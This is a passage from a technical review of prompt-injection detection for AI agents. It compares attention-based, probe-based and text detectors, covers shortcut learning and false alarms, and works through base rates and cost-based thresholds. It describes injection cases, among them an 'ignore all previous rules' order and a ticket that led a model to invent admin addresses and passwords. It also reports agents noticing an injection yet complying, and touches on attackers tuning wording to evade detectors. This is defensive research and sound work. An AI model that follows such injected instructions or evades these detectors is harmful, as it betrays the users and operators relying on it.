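### Five internal signals on the same attacks

In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (October 2026), Gupta and Tembey used a version of the role measure as a detector. They compared five internal signals from two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. Each prompt contained a trusted task, such as summarising a document, followed by a field of external content. For each model, they used 2,000 prompts with an injection in that field and 1,000 harmless prompts in the same layout.

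Gupta and Tembey's role measure is the average systemness of up to 16 tokens from the external content, whereas Ye and colleagues measured userness. Gupta and Tembey also put the external content in the user's message instead of a tool result. They call their version exploratory.

Attention Tracker, which Hung and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a different part of the model. To process a token, a language model gives each earlier token a weight, called attention, that determines how much the earlier token contributes. Each layer has several sets of these weights, known as heads. Some heads shift their attention from the user's task to an injected instruction. To find these heads, Gupta and Tembey compared 30 ordinary sentences with 30 simple injections that told the model to ignore its instructions. They kept 19 heads in Qwen and 12 in Gemma.

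At the last position of the prompt, just before the model starts its answer, each chosen head gets a focus value:

focus = *A*(task) / [*A*(task) + *A*(external content)]

Here *A* is the total attention on that part of the prompt. The score is 1 minus the average focus. If a head puts 0.30 of its attention on the task and 0.10 on the external content, its focus is 0.75, which on its own would give a score of 0.25. If an injection changes these amounts to 0.08 and 0.32, that score rises to 0.80.

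The other three signals are:

- PIShield, a linear probe on the last token of the prompt, trained to tell clean prompts from injected ones.
- An exposure probe by Dong and colleagues, trained on agent sessions to tell whether the latest tool result contained an injection.
- The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a method from Anthropic that translates activations into words the model is inclined to produce. Gupta and Tembey looked for words such as "fake", "fraud" and "injection" and trained a classifier on the results. Their version also uses the first 20 tokens of the answer, so it can't stop an answer before it begins.

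They then had each model respond to every attack, and a third model judged whether the response did what the attacker wanted. By this standard, 800 of the attacks succeeded on Qwen and 569 on Gemma. The table gives each signal's AUROC for distinguishing attacks from harmless prompts, separately for successful and failed attacks.

| Signal | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
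|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role measure | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| J-lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

The top three signals were better at picking out successful attacks on both models, and the bottom two were better at picking out failed ones. On Gemma, J-lens was barely better than guessing at picking out successful attacks.

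A single overall AUROC would hide this, because it averages the two results, weighted by the number of attacks in each group. On Qwen, where 40% of attacks succeeded, Attention Tracker's overall figure is 0.4 × 0.949 + 0.6 × 0.691, or 0.794, which is below the exposure probe's 0.836. On Gemma, PIShield has the highest overall figure, 0.935, and Attention Tracker has 0.707. A different share of successful attacks would change these overall figures even if the signals stayed the same.

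### Presence, recognition and success

A prompt can contain an injection that the model doesn't recognize, and a model that recognizes an injection may still follow it. A detector trained on one of these events (presence, recognition or compliance) may not detect the others well.

Two of the attacks on Qwen show how a detector trained to notice injections may give its highest scores to the attacks that do the least harm. In one, meeting notes contained an order to ignore all previous rules and enter an "unrestricted expert mode". Qwen refused and offered to summarise the meeting. In the other, a support ticket about travel expenses ended with an internal note asking for the addresses of administration pages instead of a normal summary. Qwen made up some likely addresses and default passwords. The order in the meeting notes is much easier to recognise as an attack, which probably also made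 it easier to refuse.

Gupta and Tembey suggest that Attention Tracker and the role measure come closer to measuring influence than recognition. To carry out an injected instruction, the model has to use the external text when it forms its answer, and attention weights partly show how much it does. The timing of the measurement doesn't explain the difference, because PIShield also uses the end of the prompt, before the answer, yet favours failed attacks.

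The study acknowledges another explanation, which is that successful attacks may differ from failed ones in wording, length or source. The researchers introduced one such difference when, to get more successes, they replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions that worked. These versions included an extra passage telling the model to treat the instruction as authoritative. They make up 234 of the 569 successes on Gemma (41%) and 53 of the 800 on Qwen (7%). If the extra passage caused the pattern, the gap between successful and failed attacks should be much wider on Gemma. The gap is about 0.25 on both models for Attention Tracker, and it is wider on Qwen for the role measure.

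Two other studies, which Gupta and Tembey summarise, separate the events more directly. Dong and colleagues examined 634 steps in which an agent running on a smaller Qwen model had received an injection and the exposure probe had detected it in the model's activations. In 47% of these steps, the agent explicitly noted the risk but did nothing to defend itself. In another 31%, it didn't mention the risk.

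Qin and colleagues trained one probe to detect injections and another to predict whether an attack would succeed. Across six models, the detection probe separated injected from clean prompts perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. Its score reached an AUROC of only 0.707 when used to rank successful attacks above failed ones, while the probe trained to predict success averaged 0.953.

The 0.707 also shows that injection detectors don't always give failed attacks higher scores than successful ones. Qin and colleagues' score was usually higher for successful attacks, whereas PIShield's was lower. Both results show that a good detector of injections can be a poor predictor of whether they will work.

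Perceived role is a fourth target. A model may represent a forged notice as a trusted message and refuse it because of the request it contains, or correctly represent a web page as tool output and follow it anyway. Of the five signals, the role measure is the closest to the definition of an imitation. But Gupta and Tembey used many kinds of injection and didn't report results for imitations of system messages separately, so the AUROCs of 0.822 and 0.802 don't show how well the measure would detect a forged reminder.

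The right detection target depends on what the operator uses the alarm for. An operator who wants to find and remove malicious pages needs to detect injections whether or not they work, because a page that fails against one model may succeed against another. If the alarm stops an agent from running a command, a signal that tracks whether the injection succeeds is more useful, because it would interrupt fewer tasks in which the agent was going to ignore the attack.

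### Finding the injected passage

All five signals give one score for the entire prompt, which doesn't identify the text to remove. *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Zhong, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes Rennervate, a detector that scores each token of the external text based on how much attention it receives from the tokens of the model's response. Rennervate then averages each score with those of neighbouring tokens, marks the suspicious tokens and finds the longest unbroken run of them. If the run is longer than a set limit, the detector raises an alarm. It can also delete the marked tokens and let the agent continue with the rest of the page.

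Requiring an unbroken run should keep a few stray tokens from setting off an alarm, but a forged notice shorter than the required run would go undetected. The method uses attention from the response, so the check cannot run until the model has begun its answer. An agent's software would have to hold back any command until the check had finished.

Zhong and colleagues trained and tested the detector on a new dataset of 100,000 injections covering five attack methods and 300 tasks. They report that it outperformed 15 other defences on five models and remained effective against attackers who knew about it and adapted.

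### Access, model size and thresholds

These methods require access to the model's activations or attention weights. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers has this access, but a developer who sends text to a closed model and gets text back does not. A role probe adds little computation because the model already computes the activations that the probe uses. With five roles and the 2,048 activations per token that Gupta and Tembey used on Qwen, the probe needs about 10,000 multiplications per token. Attention Tracker needs the full attention weights, which fast implementations of attention don't return, so the researchers had to use a slower one.

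The models were also of moderate size. Ye and colleagues used models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and Gupta and Tembey used models with 26 and 35 billion. The largest commercial models may or may not separate roles better. Gupta and Tembey tested only one prompt layout, which marked the external content more clearly than many real agents do.

The role measure may have missed short passages as well. If a forged notice makes up 5% of the external content, on average fewer than one of the 16 sampled tokens comes from it, and the rest pull the average score towards that of the harmless text.

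Gupta and Tembey didn't set a threshold for any signal, so their results don't include a false-alarm rate. We can roughly estimate detection rates by assuming that the scores of successful attacks and of harmless prompts follow bell curves of equal width. At a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts, a signal with an AUROC of 0.949 would catch about 49% of successful attacks, and one with an AUROC of 0.822 would catch about 15%. Real scores may follow other shapes.

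The attackers in this test never saw the detectors' scores. An attacker who could see them might search for wording that the model follows but that scores low. If userness causes attacks to succeed, lowering it should also weaken the attack, which would make internal signals harder to evade than a template list. Neither Ye and colleagues nor Gupta and Tembey tested this.

### Probes in production

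The developer of a closed model has full access to its activations, and Anthropic already uses probes against prompt injection. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* reproduces a statement by Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who said that Claude Opus 5's training, "prompt injection probes" and Auto Mode, a setting of the coding agent Claude Code, together reduced the success rate of such attacks to about zero.

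That figure is for all three defences combined. It doesn't show how many attacks the probes caught or how often they flagged harmless text, and Cherny's statement doesn't specify whether they were trained to detect injections, successful attacks or mistaken roles.

The model's own resistance has also changed since then. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, the new model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection evaluation in the card. Anthropic tested the model as an agent in Claude Code and in computer use without the additional safeguards it applies in production. A more resistant model and a more accurate probe would both lower the success rate of attacks. Judging the probes therefore requires running the same model on the same attacks with and without them, and counting the probes' alarms on ordinary tool output.

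## Harmless text that looks like a system message

Most of what an agent reads looks nothing like an attack, so a detector can raise few alarms on ordinary tool output and still be poor at recognizing attacks. Legitimate text with the same format or wording as a fake system message is a much harder test. For example, a security bulletin may quote a forged reminder, a build tool may print its notices in a labelled block, and a customer may write "please ignore my previous email".

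If a test set has no harmless texts that look like system messages, a detector can score well by relying on superficial features of the attacks. For example, if every attack in the set is inside a certain tag and no harmless text is, a program that only searches for the tag gets a perfect AUROC of 1.0. In real use, it would flag every harmless notice with that tag. Text length and position in the conversation can cause the same problem if they differ between the attacks and the harmless texts.

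### Passing the test without reading the text

Kale and Vishwanath looked for these shortcuts in linear probes that screen an agent's tool output. They used AgentDojo, a public benchmark that simulates four applications: banking, an office workspace, Slack and travel booking. In each run, an agent works on a user's task. In most runs, an attacker has also placed a request in a file, email or other data that the agent reads.

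The standard evaluation of such probes uses only attacked runs. It labels the moments just after the agent reads injected text as attacks and all other moments as harmless. But the two groups differ in more than the injection. In AgentDojo, injections appear at predictable points in a run and usually make the tool output longer.

To test how much these differences reveal, Kale and Vishwanath trained a classifier on seven numbers that don't depend on the model or the text's content. Four describe position: the step number, the number of messages so far, the number of tool outputs so far, and whether the latest message is a tool output. The other three are the lengths of the whole prompt, the newest tool output, and all tool outputs combined.

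This classifier reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 in applications it had trained on and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones. The actual probes scored 0.97 to 1.00, and the four position numbers alone gave 0.80 to 0.86. Li, Fan and Zhuang had earlier found that a similar baseline scored 1.000 for one web agent.

A probe's near-perfect score on this test is therefore weak evidence that it detects injections. The score also doesn't prove that the probe uses position or length, since a probe that detected injections would score just as well.

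### Five versions of one moment

To separate the two explanations, Kale and Vishwanath changed the text at a single point in the conversation and kept the rest the same. They ran six open models from four families, with 8 to 31 billion parameters, about 23,000 times each. The runs covered every pairing of a user task with an attacker task, in six attack formats and without any attack.

The test cases come from one of the formats. It is a block of text that presents the attacker's request as an important message from the user and ends with the user's name. With this format, the agents carried out the request in 9% to 30% of runs, depending on the model. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill saved in a file, and the file contains one of the following.

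| Test case | What the bill contains | Should the probe flag it? |
|---|---|---|
| Real attack | The signed block, with an order to send money to the attacker | Yes |
| Plain-text attack | The same order without the block | Yes |
| Clean twin | No added text | No |
| Harmless look-alike | The signed block, with news that a planning review has moved to Friday | No |
| Harmless instruction | A sentence asking a human reader to bring a laptop to a workshop | No |

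The clean twin comes from a separate run without an attack, so the two conversations could have diverged before this point. For four of the models, the researchers inserted the injection into a sample of the clean runs, and 85% to 89% of the resulting prompts matched the attacked ones exactly.

The "standard probe" follows the recipe of Dong and colleagues, whose exposure probe Gupta and Tembey also tested. Kale and Vishwanath compared it with a regularized logistic regression, which they trained once on the same standard data and once with extra harmless examples called matched negatives. For each test case, the table gives the median share that each probe flagged across the six models. The probes had trained on the same applications but mostly on different tasks, and they used the default alarm threshold of 0.5.

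| Probe | Clean twins | Look-alikes | Harmless instructions | Plain-text attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard probe | 80% | 98% | 90% | 98% |
| New classifier, standard data | 59% | 95% | 81% | 97% |
| New classifier, matched negatives | 17% | 11% | 33% | 96% |

The first column is the strongest evidence against the standard probe. A clean twin has no added text, so the probe was reacting to the moment in the conversation. It also responded to the injection to some extent, since it ranked real attacks above their twins with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.65 to 0.75 for the seven numbers. With matched negatives, the AUROC rose to 0.98. All three probes scored close to 1.00 on the standard evaluation, so it could not have shown this improvement.

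### Which data removed which shortcut

A matched negative is a harmless training example that shares with an attack some feature the probe should ignore. For every attack in the signed block, Kale and Vishwanath added its clean twin, in the same position, and a harmless look-alike with the same position and formatting. They also added the remaining moments from the clean runs as harmless examples, and the attacker's request in plain text as another attack.

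A linear probe gives a moment with activations *h* a score of *w* · *h* plus a constant, so an attack and its clean twin differ in score by

*w* · (*h*(attack) − *h*(twin))

Any part of the activations that reflects only position is the same for both texts in a pair and cancels out, so the probe has to separate them using something the injection changed. When the harmless text looks like a system message, the part that reflects formatting also cancels out, and the remaining difference is mainly the request.

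Adding one kind of data at a time confirmed that the two shortcuts were separate. These figures are again medians at the default threshold, for the new classifier in familiar applications.

| Training data | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Standard data | 57% | 96% |
| Plus clean moments from other positions | 45% | 94% |
| Plus clean twins | 22% | 89% |
| Plus look-alikes | 37% | 12% |
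| Plus twins and look-alikes | 16% | 9% |

Clean twins mostly removed the position shortcut but left the formatting shortcut nearly intact. Look-alikes reduced the formatting shortcut much more. Clean examples from other positions helped far less than the same number of twins, so an operator needs harmless examples from the points where attacks occur. Adding plain-text attacks had little effect on either shortcut.

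Adding the look-alikes to the training data also halved false alarms on harmless instructions, from 85% to 42%, although no probe had trained on such instructions. The researchers added only 445 to 584 look-alikes per model, and the same number of twins, many of them repeats of the same clean moment. Each model's training set had at least 12,000 standard negatives.

### Formats without their own look-alikes

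The harmless look-alikes in the training data all used the signed block. The other five formats appeared only in attacks, so the probe could still have learned to treat them as signs of an attack. To check, Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices after two of the other openings: the word "TODO" and a header that imitates a system message.

In familiar applications, the classifier trained on standard data flagged 92% of these notices. With matched negatives it flagged 49%, far more than the 11% for look-alikes in the signed block. In new applications the figures were 69% and 21%. The fix therefore only partly carried over, and Kale and Vishwanath suggest training on look-alikes in every format. That works for formats the operator knows about, but an attacker can invent new ones.

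Whether all of that 49% should count as false alarms depends on the detector's purpose. Kale and Vishwanath call a text an injection only if it asks the agent for something the user didn't request, so they count a notice about a meeting as harmless whatever its header. But a notice in a stranger's file with a header that falsely attributes it to the system is still a forgery, and an operator who wants to catch forged system messages may want the alarm. Alarms on the clean twins are false alarms for either purpose, because the twins contain nothing forged.

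### Thresholds in familiar and new applications

An operator can replace the default threshold. Kale and Vishwanath tried two stricter ones, each chosen to flag 1% of normal tool outputs. They set one using traffic from the applications that supplied the training data and the other using traffic from the application under test. Setting either threshold requires no examples of attacks.

They then measured the share of successful attacks (those the agent fell for) that each detector flagged. To test the detectors on new applications, they trained them on two of the four applications and tested them on the other two, in all six combinations. The last column gives results for a text filter that doesn't use the model's activations.

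| Where tested | Traffic used for the threshold | Standard probe | New classifier, standard data | New classifier, matched negatives | Text filter, matched negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar applications | Training applications | 79% | 91% | 95% | 100% |
| Familiar applications | Application under test | 86% | 86% | 94% | 96% |
| New applications | Training applications | 80% | 69% | 82% | 38% |
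| New applications | Application under test | 87% | 82% | 74% | 87% |

In the top row, the new probe stopped 95% of successful attacks and the standard probe stopped 79%, but most of the gain came from the classifier, which reached 91% without the new data. The medians are also based on only 48 to 163 successful attacks per model. The new probe was clearly better than the standard one on three of the six models, and clearly better than the same classifier without the new data on only one.

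At this threshold, the new data reduced false alarms on look-alikes. The new probe flagged 2% of them, compared with 44% for the same classifier without the new data and 22% for the standard probe. On harmless instructions, the new probe was hardly better than the standard probe, flagging 12% rather than 14%.

The order is reversed in the bottom row, where the threshold was set on the new application's own traffic. The standard probe stopped 87% of successful attacks and the new probe 74%, with similar false-alarm rates. Kale and Vishwanath explain that a threshold this strict lies above most clean twins, even for a probe that scores them too high, while most successful attacks score higher still. The threshold therefore already prevents most of the false alarms that the shortcut would cause, so training the shortcut away helps less.

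The medians also hide large differences between models, so an operator can't use them to tell which probe would suit a given model. At this threshold, the new probe stopped 64% of successful attacks on Gemma-4-31B and the standard probe stopped 40%. On gpt-oss-20b, the new probe stopped 59% and the standard probe stopped 82%.

The new probe gives lower scores overall in unseen applications. At the default threshold, it flagged only 6% of clean twins and 10% of look-alikes in those applications, but it caught only 58% of plain-text attacks, compared with 95% for the standard probe. When the threshold was set on the new application's traffic, most of the attacks the probe missed were ones the agent ignored, on four of the six models.

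An imported threshold may also produce more false alarms than intended. In new applications, a threshold meant to flag 1% of normal outputs flagged 2% to 11% with the standard probe and 1% to 7% with the new one.

### A filter that counts words

The text filter in the table counts the words and word pairs in the latest tool output, gives rare ones more weight, and feeds the result to a logistic regression. It doesn't use the text's position in the conversation, but it can still learn formatting. When trained on the standard data, it flagged 81% of harmless look-alikes in familiar applications. When trained with matched negatives, it flagged 4%, so matched negatives help even a detector that doesn't use the model's internals.

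In new applications, this filter stopped 87% of successful attacks with a threshold set on the application's own traffic, but only 38% with one set on another application's traffic. Different applications use different words, which probably shifts all the scores. The new probe's threshold transferred much better to new applications, and the probe was better at catching plain-text attacks.

When trained on the standard data, the same filter stopped 99% of successful attacks in new applications, using a threshold set on each application's own traffic. This was the study's best result for that setting. But the filter also scored most harmless look-alikes higher than their clean versions, so it was probably recognizing the signed block. This works on AgentDojo because its attacks reuse a few fixed formats, but an attacker who wrote a different block could evade the filter.

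### The cost of false alarms and the study's limits

These detectors are first filters, so each false alarm leads to a second check, typically by a slower language model. Kale and Vishwanath estimated how many outputs would need this check if 1% of tool outputs contained an attack. At the default threshold in familiar applications, the standard probe would send a median of 315,000 of every million outputs to the second check, and the new probe would send 74,000. If each check took one second, that would be about 88 hours of checking for the standard probe and 21 hours for the new one. Both would catch at least 99% of successful attacks.

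A stricter threshold, set on the training applications' traffic, reduced the number of checks further, to about 20,000 per million for both probes, though they then missed some successful attacks. Matched negatives therefore lose most of their advantage in the number of checks once an operator sets the threshold carefully, unless the traffic contains many instructions to human readers. If half of all normal outputs in a new application contained such an instruction, Kale and Vishwanath project that the standard probe would need 81,000 checks and the new probe 45,000, with thresholds set on that application's own traffic.

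These results come from one simulated benchmark with one system prompt. AgentDojo also reuses a single attacker account in each application, such as one bank account number, so a probe trained there may partly have learned to recognize the account. This can't explain the results in new applications, where the accounts are different and the new probe still ranked attacks above their twins with an AUROC of 0.92. The researchers didn't test attackers who try to fool the probe, and they compared it with a simple word filter but not with the trained text detectors that many operators use.

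### NotInject and attack vocabulary

Several studies have tested those trained detectors on harmless text that shares words, but not formatting, with attacks. The usual test set is NotInject, which *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) introduced to measure how often detectors react to single words. *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the final version of that paper and renames its detector.

To build NotInject, the researchers ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of harmless prompts, then picked those that ranked much higher in the attacks. A language model and three people with security expertise removed words that had no real link to attacks. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless texts around the remaining words, 113 with one of the words, 113 with two and 113 with three. Munirathinam's local alignment caused extra false alarms on this set.

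Li and Liu compared the share of these texts that each detector correctly passed with the share of attacks it caught in two other benchmarks.

| Detector | NotInject texts passed | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's PromptGuard | 0.9% | 97.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 56.6% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o, used as a judge | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| PIGuard (then InjecGuard) | 87.3% | 77.4% |
| LakeraGuard | 87.6% | 53.2% |
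| LlamaGuard3 | 99.7% | 28.3% |

Every text in NotInject is harmless, so a detector that never raises an alarm would score 100%. This makes it misleading to treat a score of 50% as equivalent to guessing, as Li and Liu do. LlamaGuard3 almost never raises an alarm, so the NotInject score is informative only alongside the share of attacks caught.

Without using NotInject, PIGuard's training method finds the words that mislead a detector. The researchers first trained the detector normally and then gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an injection, so any token it flagged revealed a bias. GPT-4o-mini wrote 1,000 harmless texts using these tokens, and the researchers retrained the detector from scratch with the texts added to the training data. The new detector passed 87.3% of NotInject texts, up from 64.3%, and caught 77.4% of attacks, up from 76.0%.

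These 1,000 texts work much like matched negatives, except that they share the attacks' vocabulary. An earlier step in the same project, without these texts, added attacks in 17 formats, such as HTML and log files. This raised the share of attacks caught but lowered the share of NotInject texts passed from 75.2% to 64.3%. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) points out that PIGuard's method controls for trigger words but not for where in the input an instruction appears.

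Newer detectors do better on NotInject. *CourtGuard* (2025) tested two detectors built on small language models. Both correctly passed more than 90% of the texts, and about 99% with the better model. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight guard models, two of which raised no false alarms. The worst, Granite, wrongly flagged 1.8% of the texts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three.

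The guard models' scores are less impressive than they look, because these models screen for harmful content in general, not for injections. LlamaGuard3, one of the eight, wrongly flagged only one NotInject text in this study. It also flagged only one in Li and Liu's study, but it missed most attacks there.

### False alarms on ordinary tool output

A detector that scores well on NotInject can still raise many false alarms in an agent. *Passing the Test You Trained On* ran the correct tool calls for AgentDojo's tasks without any attacker, so the tool outputs were certain to be harmless. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of them. If the agent's software dropped every flagged output, 59.8% of the tasks would fail. One output contained only a field name and the words "Password updated", and PIGuard gave it the highest possible score, 1.00.

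That message contains no instruction, and the layout of such data seems to cause some of the false alarms. On a related set of outputs, removing the field names and keeping only the values cut PIGuard's false alarms from 20.0% to 6.7%, while detection barely changed. But with false alarms held to 1%, PIGuard caught only 2.1% of AgentDojo's injections, compared with 95.1% in a benchmark of emails, tables and code that resembled its training data.

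Some newer detectors had few false alarms on the same outputs and caught far more attacks. Horizon-Labs flagged no harmless outputs at its default threshold and caught 82.2% of injections with false alarms held to 1%. On the same measures, Wolf Defender flagged 0.9% of harmless outputs and caught 73.8% of injections, and the larger version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged 0.6% and caught 69.4%.

The study attributes such differences to the form of the training examples. PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 attack instructions in another benchmark, but as short prompts. When the benchmark's instructions appeared inside tool outputs, PIGuard detected 52.1% of those it had trained on and 55.8% of the others, so training on an attack's wording didn't help when the format was unfamiliar. Horizon-Labs was trained on structured tool output with planted instructions.

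Harmless training examples can be just as narrow. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a detector that had an F1 score of 0.988 on ordinary test data but flagged 31% of 872 harmless prompts. These prompts came from public collections and were selected because they touched on topics such as security or system prompts. Adding harmless training examples written to resemble attacks nearly eliminated false alarms on similar purpose-written texts, but the false alarm rate on the public prompts stayed far above the researchers' 10% target.

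A higher threshold would not have solved this. On the full set of difficult harmless prompts, one trained version of the detector scored about 32% at 0.9 or higher and about 63% at 0.1 or lower, with few in between. Shire and Kim found no threshold in any of five training runs that kept F1 at 0.95 or higher with false alarms on at most 10% of the prompts from public collections.

Shire and Kim also altered some of the difficult prompts in three ways: wrapping them in JSON, surrounding them with other text, and adding an opening that resembles a system prompt. The detector flagged 81% of the altered prompts, compared with 38% of the full set they came from. Shire and Kim advise the most caution about the prompts with the false opening, because that opening may make a borderline text no longer clearly harmless.

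## Weighing missed attacks against false alarms

The same threshold can be too strict for one operator and too loose for another, even if both run the same detector. The conformal rule can hold false alarms to a chosen rate, but the operator still has to choose that rate. The choice depends on how common attacks are, how much harm each kind of error does, and what the software does after an alarm.

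### How many alarms are real

If a detector catches 95% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless texts, the share of its alarms that are real depends heavily on the base rate of attacks.

| Share of texts that are attacks | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,500 of 10,000 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 950 of 1,000 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 of 100 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

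The number of false alarms hardly changes, because almost all the texts are harmless in every row. If *π* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = *πd* / [*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*]

When attacks are rare, about half the alarms are real if the false-alarm rate *f* equals *πd*, the base rate times the detection rate. At a base rate of 0.01% and a detection rate of 95%, that means one false alarm in roughly 10,500 harmless texts. By the rule of three, an operator would need to test more than 30,000 independent harmless texts without an alarm to confirm a rate that low.

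The acceptable share of false alarms depends on the response each alarm requires. An operator may accept eleven or twelve alarms for every real attack if each one only triggers a quick automatic check, but probably not if each one wakes an engineer at night.

### How often outside text contains an injection

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* estimates that about 8 in every million pages on the public web contain injections, based on the 12,075 injections the researchers found on 9,676 pages after checking their keyword matches. At that rate, the detector above would raise about 1,300 false alarms for each real one.

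The keyword search wrongly matched only about 9 pages per million, but slightly more than half of the pages it matched contained no injection. When Google scanned pages from Common Crawl, the public web archive that the study also used, it reported an "overwhelming number of false positive detections", many of them in research papers and security articles about prompt injection. According to SecurityWeek, Google used its Gemini model and human reviewers to filter out the false positives.

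An agent may encounter injections more or less often than 8 pages per million suggests. The search matched only listed phrases, so it must have missed some injections. Those it found were on just 285 of 24.8 million hosts, and an agent that visits one of these hosts every day will see far more than the average. Many of the injections were fairly harmless, and the most common template was an instruction to return random numbers. In tests, 13 models complied at most 8% of the time. Since 99% of the injections were open attempts to override the model's task, forged system notices may be rarer still, or they may use wording that the search didn't cover.

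Job applications contain much more injected text. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 résumés from the recruiting company hireEZ. Their detector flagged about 1% for text that software can read but people can't see, such as white letters on a white page. In the dataset that went back furthest, the rate was 0.6% to 0.8% until 2023 and rose to about 1.2% in 2024. It fell to 0.67% by late 2025, so a threshold chosen for the 2024 rate would have been out of date by then.

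More than 90% of the flagged résumés contained only hidden keywords, such as extra skills, and no instruction. The base rate is about 1% for an operator who wants to catch any hidden text, but about 0.07% for one who cares only about hidden instructions, going by the shares in the two datasets.

The 1% figure is uncertain. The researchers estimate that 14% of the detector's alarms were false, which would put the true rate slightly lower. They inspected 100 résumés that two detectors had passed and found no hidden text. But by the rule of three, this is consistent with hidden text in up to 3% of the passed résumés, so the true rate could be several times higher.

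The résumé study also tested three general injection detectors on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which had hidden text. The false-alarm counts below follow from the reported precision.

| Detector | Caught, of 100 | False alarms, of 9,900 | Share of alarms that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel | 87 | more than 9,000 | 0.9% |
| PromptArmor | 7 | 5 | 58.3% |
| PromptGuard | 5 | 6 | 45.5% |

DataSentinel had an 87% detection rate, but it flagged nearly every résumé. If résumés had been flagged at random, 1% of the alarms would have been real. The other two detectors raised few false alarms, but they look for instructions, and few of these résumés contained any.

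### Detection at very low false-alarm rates

If attacks are rare, an operator needs to know how many a detector catches when it flags at most one in a thousand harmless texts. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) measured this for several detectors on about 24,000 texts. The table compares the paper's detector with Meta's PromptGuard and with InjecGuard, the earlier version of PIGuard.

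| Detector | AUROC | Caught at 1% false alarms | At 0.1% | At 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptShield | 0.998 | 94.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |
| PromptGuard | 0.874 | 12.8% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 6.6% | 4.3% |

PromptShield's AUROC is almost perfect, yet the detector misses more than half the attacks at the strictest setting. PromptGuard's AUROC is well above InjecGuard's, but neither detector is consistently better at low false-alarm rates. InjecGuard catches more attacks at false-alarm rates of 1% and 0.05%, while PromptGuard catches more at 0.1%.

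Meta reported that PromptGuard caught 71% of attacks at a 1% false alarm rate on Meta's own test data. To reach the same false alarm rate on the new benchmark, Jacob and colleagues had to raise PromptGuard's threshold from 0.5 to 0.99988, and at that threshold it caught 12.8% of attacks.

PromptShield had an advantage in this comparison because its training data included the same four attack templates as much of the test data, though with different linking phrases and underlying texts. Its size, 8 billion parameters, also helped. A version with 184 million parameters, closer in size to the other two, caught 43.2% of attacks at a 1% false alarm rate.

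The figures for the strictest false-alarm limits are also fragile. A rate of 0.05% allows at most 12 false alarms among the 24,000 texts, so a few unusual texts determine the threshold. Jacob and colleagues chose the thresholds on the test data and say they should have used separate data.

The benchmark labels ordinary chatbot messages harmless because users are unlikely to attack themselves. A model provider that scans all its traffic therefore has a much lower base rate of attacks than an application that scans only web pages and emails. Skipping text that an attacker can't influence raises the share of alarms that are real without any change to the detector.

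### Choosing a threshold by expected cost

Let *c*(miss) be the cost of a missed attack and *c*(false) the cost of a false alarm. At a threshold *t*, the average cost per text is

cost(*t*) = *π*[1 − *d*(*t*)]*c*(miss) + (1 − *π*)*f*(*t*)*c*(false)

and the best threshold is the one with the lowest cost. If the detector gives a reliable probability *p* that a text is an attack, the rule is simpler. Letting the text through costs *p* × *c*(miss) on average, and stopping it costs (1 − *p*) × *c*(false), so the detector should raise an alarm when

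*p* > *c*(false) / [*c*(false) + *c*(miss)]

An operator who scores texts by their cosine similarity to a template list has to compare the harm from missed attacks and false alarms at different thresholds, because a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that a text has an 80% chance of being an attack.

The costs in these two examples are invented. When its detector raises an alarm, a voice assistant reminds the user which app she is talking to. A needless reminder takes a few seconds of her time, valued at 1 cent, and a missed attack costs $50 on average. The second system responds to an alarm by blocking an agent's payment. Wrongly blocking a payment costs $20 in late fees and staff time, and letting a fraudulent one through costs $2,000. By the probability rule, the assistant should give the reminder if the chance of an attack is above 0.02%, and the payment system should block a payment only if the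 chance is above about 1%.

The next table gives the total cost for a million texts, 0.01% of which are attacks. The figures use PromptShield's detection rates as an example, although PromptShield is not a detector for voice apps, and assume that every detected attack is stopped.

| False-alarm rate | Attacks caught | Cost with spoken reminders | Cost with blocked payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0% | $5,000 | $200,000 |
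| 1% | 94.8% | $360 | $210,000 |
| 0.5% | 87.8% | $660 | $124,000 |
| 0.1% | 65.3% | $1,740 | $89,000 |
| 0.05% | 47.5% | $2,630 | $115,000 |

For reminders, the loosest threshold in the table results in the least total harm, and an even looser one might result in less. For payments, that same threshold results in more harm than having no detector, and the best false-alarm rate in the table is 0.1%. If attacks on payments were ten times as common, the best rate would be 1%.

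The reminder looks somewhat better in the table than it is, because it stops an attack only if the user heeds it. Users who get many needless reminders may start ignoring them, so each false alarm can also make later, real alarms less effective.

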